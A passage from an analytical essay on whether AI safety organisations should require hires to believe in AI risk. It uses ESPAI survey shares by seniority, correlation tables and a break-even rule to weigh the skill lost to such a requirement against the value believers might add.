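All these losses are estimated on the assumption that belief is unrelated to skill. The 2023 ESPAI offers a rough check, because Grace and colleagues report how many respondents in each seniority group gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes from high-level machine intelligence.

| Group | Share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
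| At least 100 citations | 62.3% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| Started PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
| Started PhD by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Started PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| At least 5 years in current field | 54.4% |
| At least 10 years in current field | 51.4% |
| At least 20 years in current field | 48.0% |

Belief does not vary consistently with citations. The share of respondents who hold it is slightly above average among those with at least 100 citations and slightly below average among those with at least 10,000. The share declines more clearly with time in the field. If a tenth of respondents had been in their field for 20 years (a guess), the fall from 57.8% to 48% would correspond to a correlation of about −0.14 between experience and belief.

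Even that may be partly chance. Grace and colleagues don't give the size of each group in this comparison, but their charts of HLMI forecasts include only 229 people when split by citation count and 208 when split by time in the field. In a subgroup of 50 people, the sampling error would be about 14 points either way. The comparison also uses a 5% threshold on the outcomes question, so it doesn't show how many senior researchers would pass a 10% or 25% threshold on the extinction questions.

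Seniority is a weak proxy for skill. Citations accumulate with age and depend heavily on coauthors and the size of the subfield. Years in a field measure experience, which may not help much if the methods a team needs are two years old. The MATS applicants offer a more direct comparison. Those who agreed with the fellowship's ranking of AI risks were somewhat more likely to be chosen by mentors, but the mentors may have favored them for agreeing.

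The true correlation could therefore be slightly positive or slightly negative. The next table shows how much that would matter for 50 hires from 1,000, if the employer can rank candidates perfectly by skill.

| Correlation between belief and skill | Average hire at 10% threshold | Loss | Average hire at 25% threshold | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.59 | 0.48 | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 1.76 | 0.30 | 1.42 | 0.64 |
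| +0.2 | 1.90 | 0.16 | 1.65 | 0.41 |

At the 25% threshold, a correlation between belief and skill too weak for an interviewer to notice can increase the loss by 40% or more if it is negative, or reduce it by about a third if it is positive. Even a positive correlation can't turn the loss into a gain, because an employer that ranks skill perfectly could hire the same skilled believers without the requirement.

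If skill tests are imperfect, belief could help the employer predict skill that the tests miss. With a test validity of 0.5 and a correlation of +0.2 between belief and skill, the loss falls to 0.01 at the 10% threshold and 0.09 at 25%, assuming the test's errors are unrelated to belief. With a stronger correlation, the requirement could improve the average skill of hires. Nobody has shown that such a correlation exists among machine learning researchers.

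### The break-even rule

A belief requirement is worthwhile only if the extra value believers add exceeds the loss in skill. Believers might add value by staying longer, needing less supervision or choosing more useful problems. Let *v* be how much more a believer contributes than an equally skilled non-believer, in standard deviations of skill.

The employer doesn't gain *v* on every hire, because some of the people it would have chosen on skill alone are believers anyway. If belief and skill are unrelated, a share *s* of them are, and the requirement changes only the rest. It therefore pays if:

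*v* × (1 − *s*) > loss of skill per hire

| Eligible, out of 1,000 | Loss per hire | Hires who would believe anyway | Smallest *v* that pays | Smallest *v* at validity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 778 | 0.11 | 78% | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 510 | 0.30 | 51% | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 260 | 0.64 | 26% | 0.87 | 0.43 |

With strong self-selection, the requirement lowers the quality of hires by 0.11 instead of 0.64, but the smallest *v* that makes the requirement worthwhile falls only from 0.87 to 0.48. The loss is small partly because the requirement has little effect overall, so it also brings little benefit.

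Interviewers' mistakes raise the smallest *v* that justifies the requirement. In the earlier example of imperfect interviews at a 25% threshold, 382 of 1,000 candidates passed and 61% of them held the belief. Hiring the best 50 of those 382 lowers skill by 0.44 standard deviations and raises the share of believers by 35 percentage points, compared with 74 if interviewers make no mistakes. The smallest *v* that justifies the requirement is then about 1.2 (0.44 ÷ 0.35), up from 0.87 without mistakes.

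An employer that can estimate *v* can do better than a strict requirement by adding *v* to each believer's skill score and hiring whoever has the highest total. If *v* is 0.5, a sceptic who is 0.8 standard deviations better than the nearest believer gets the job, and one who is 0.3 better doesn't. A strict requirement is equivalent to setting *v* to infinity, which makes sense only if the employer thinks no amount of skill could make up for a lack of belief.

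### What hires would do otherwise

The calculation so far includes only what people contribute in the job. An employer that cares about AI safety as a whole, and not just its own results, might also consider what each candidate would do if rejected. Someone deeply worried about AI would probably find other useful work, while an unconvinced engineer might go to an advertising company. If so, hiring the engineer can add more to AI safety overall, even if the worried candidate would be better at the job.

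Suppose, using invented figures, that a believer would contribute 10 units in the job and 7 in another safety job, while an engineer who doesn't believe in AI risk would contribute 8 in the job and nothing elsewhere. Hiring the believer adds 3 units and hiring the engineer adds 8. The difference is larger if the engineer would otherwise speed up the development of dangerous systems.

That comparison assumes the other safety job would stay empty without the believer. If a third person would fill it and contribute 6 units, hiring the believer produces 16 units across the two jobs (10 + 6), and hiring the engineer produces 15 (8 + 7). The argument is strongest for roles that need experienced people and stay open for months, and weak for fellowships with many good applicants for each place. One proponent expected it to change very few hiring decisions.

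Defenders of belief requirements reply that unconvinced staff may choose less useful problems. A researcher who wants publications might pick an easily published question over one that matters for safety, or might not mention a finding that makes three months of their work irrelevant. Managers can't easily detect this, because the work may be technically excellent. In the example with an empty second job, the engineer's advantage disappears if poor choices reduce their contribution from 8 units to 3.

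This reply matters a lot for a research lead, who chooses the problems, and much less for an engineer whose tasks come from someone else and whose results are easy to check. An employer could therefore require belief only of the people who set direction. If it hired 50 people on skill alone from a group like ESPAI's respondents, about 13 of them would already pass at 25%. If only 10 of the 50 will choose the problems, the requirement would lower the quality of hires by almost nothing, provided that enough of those 13 are suited to lead.
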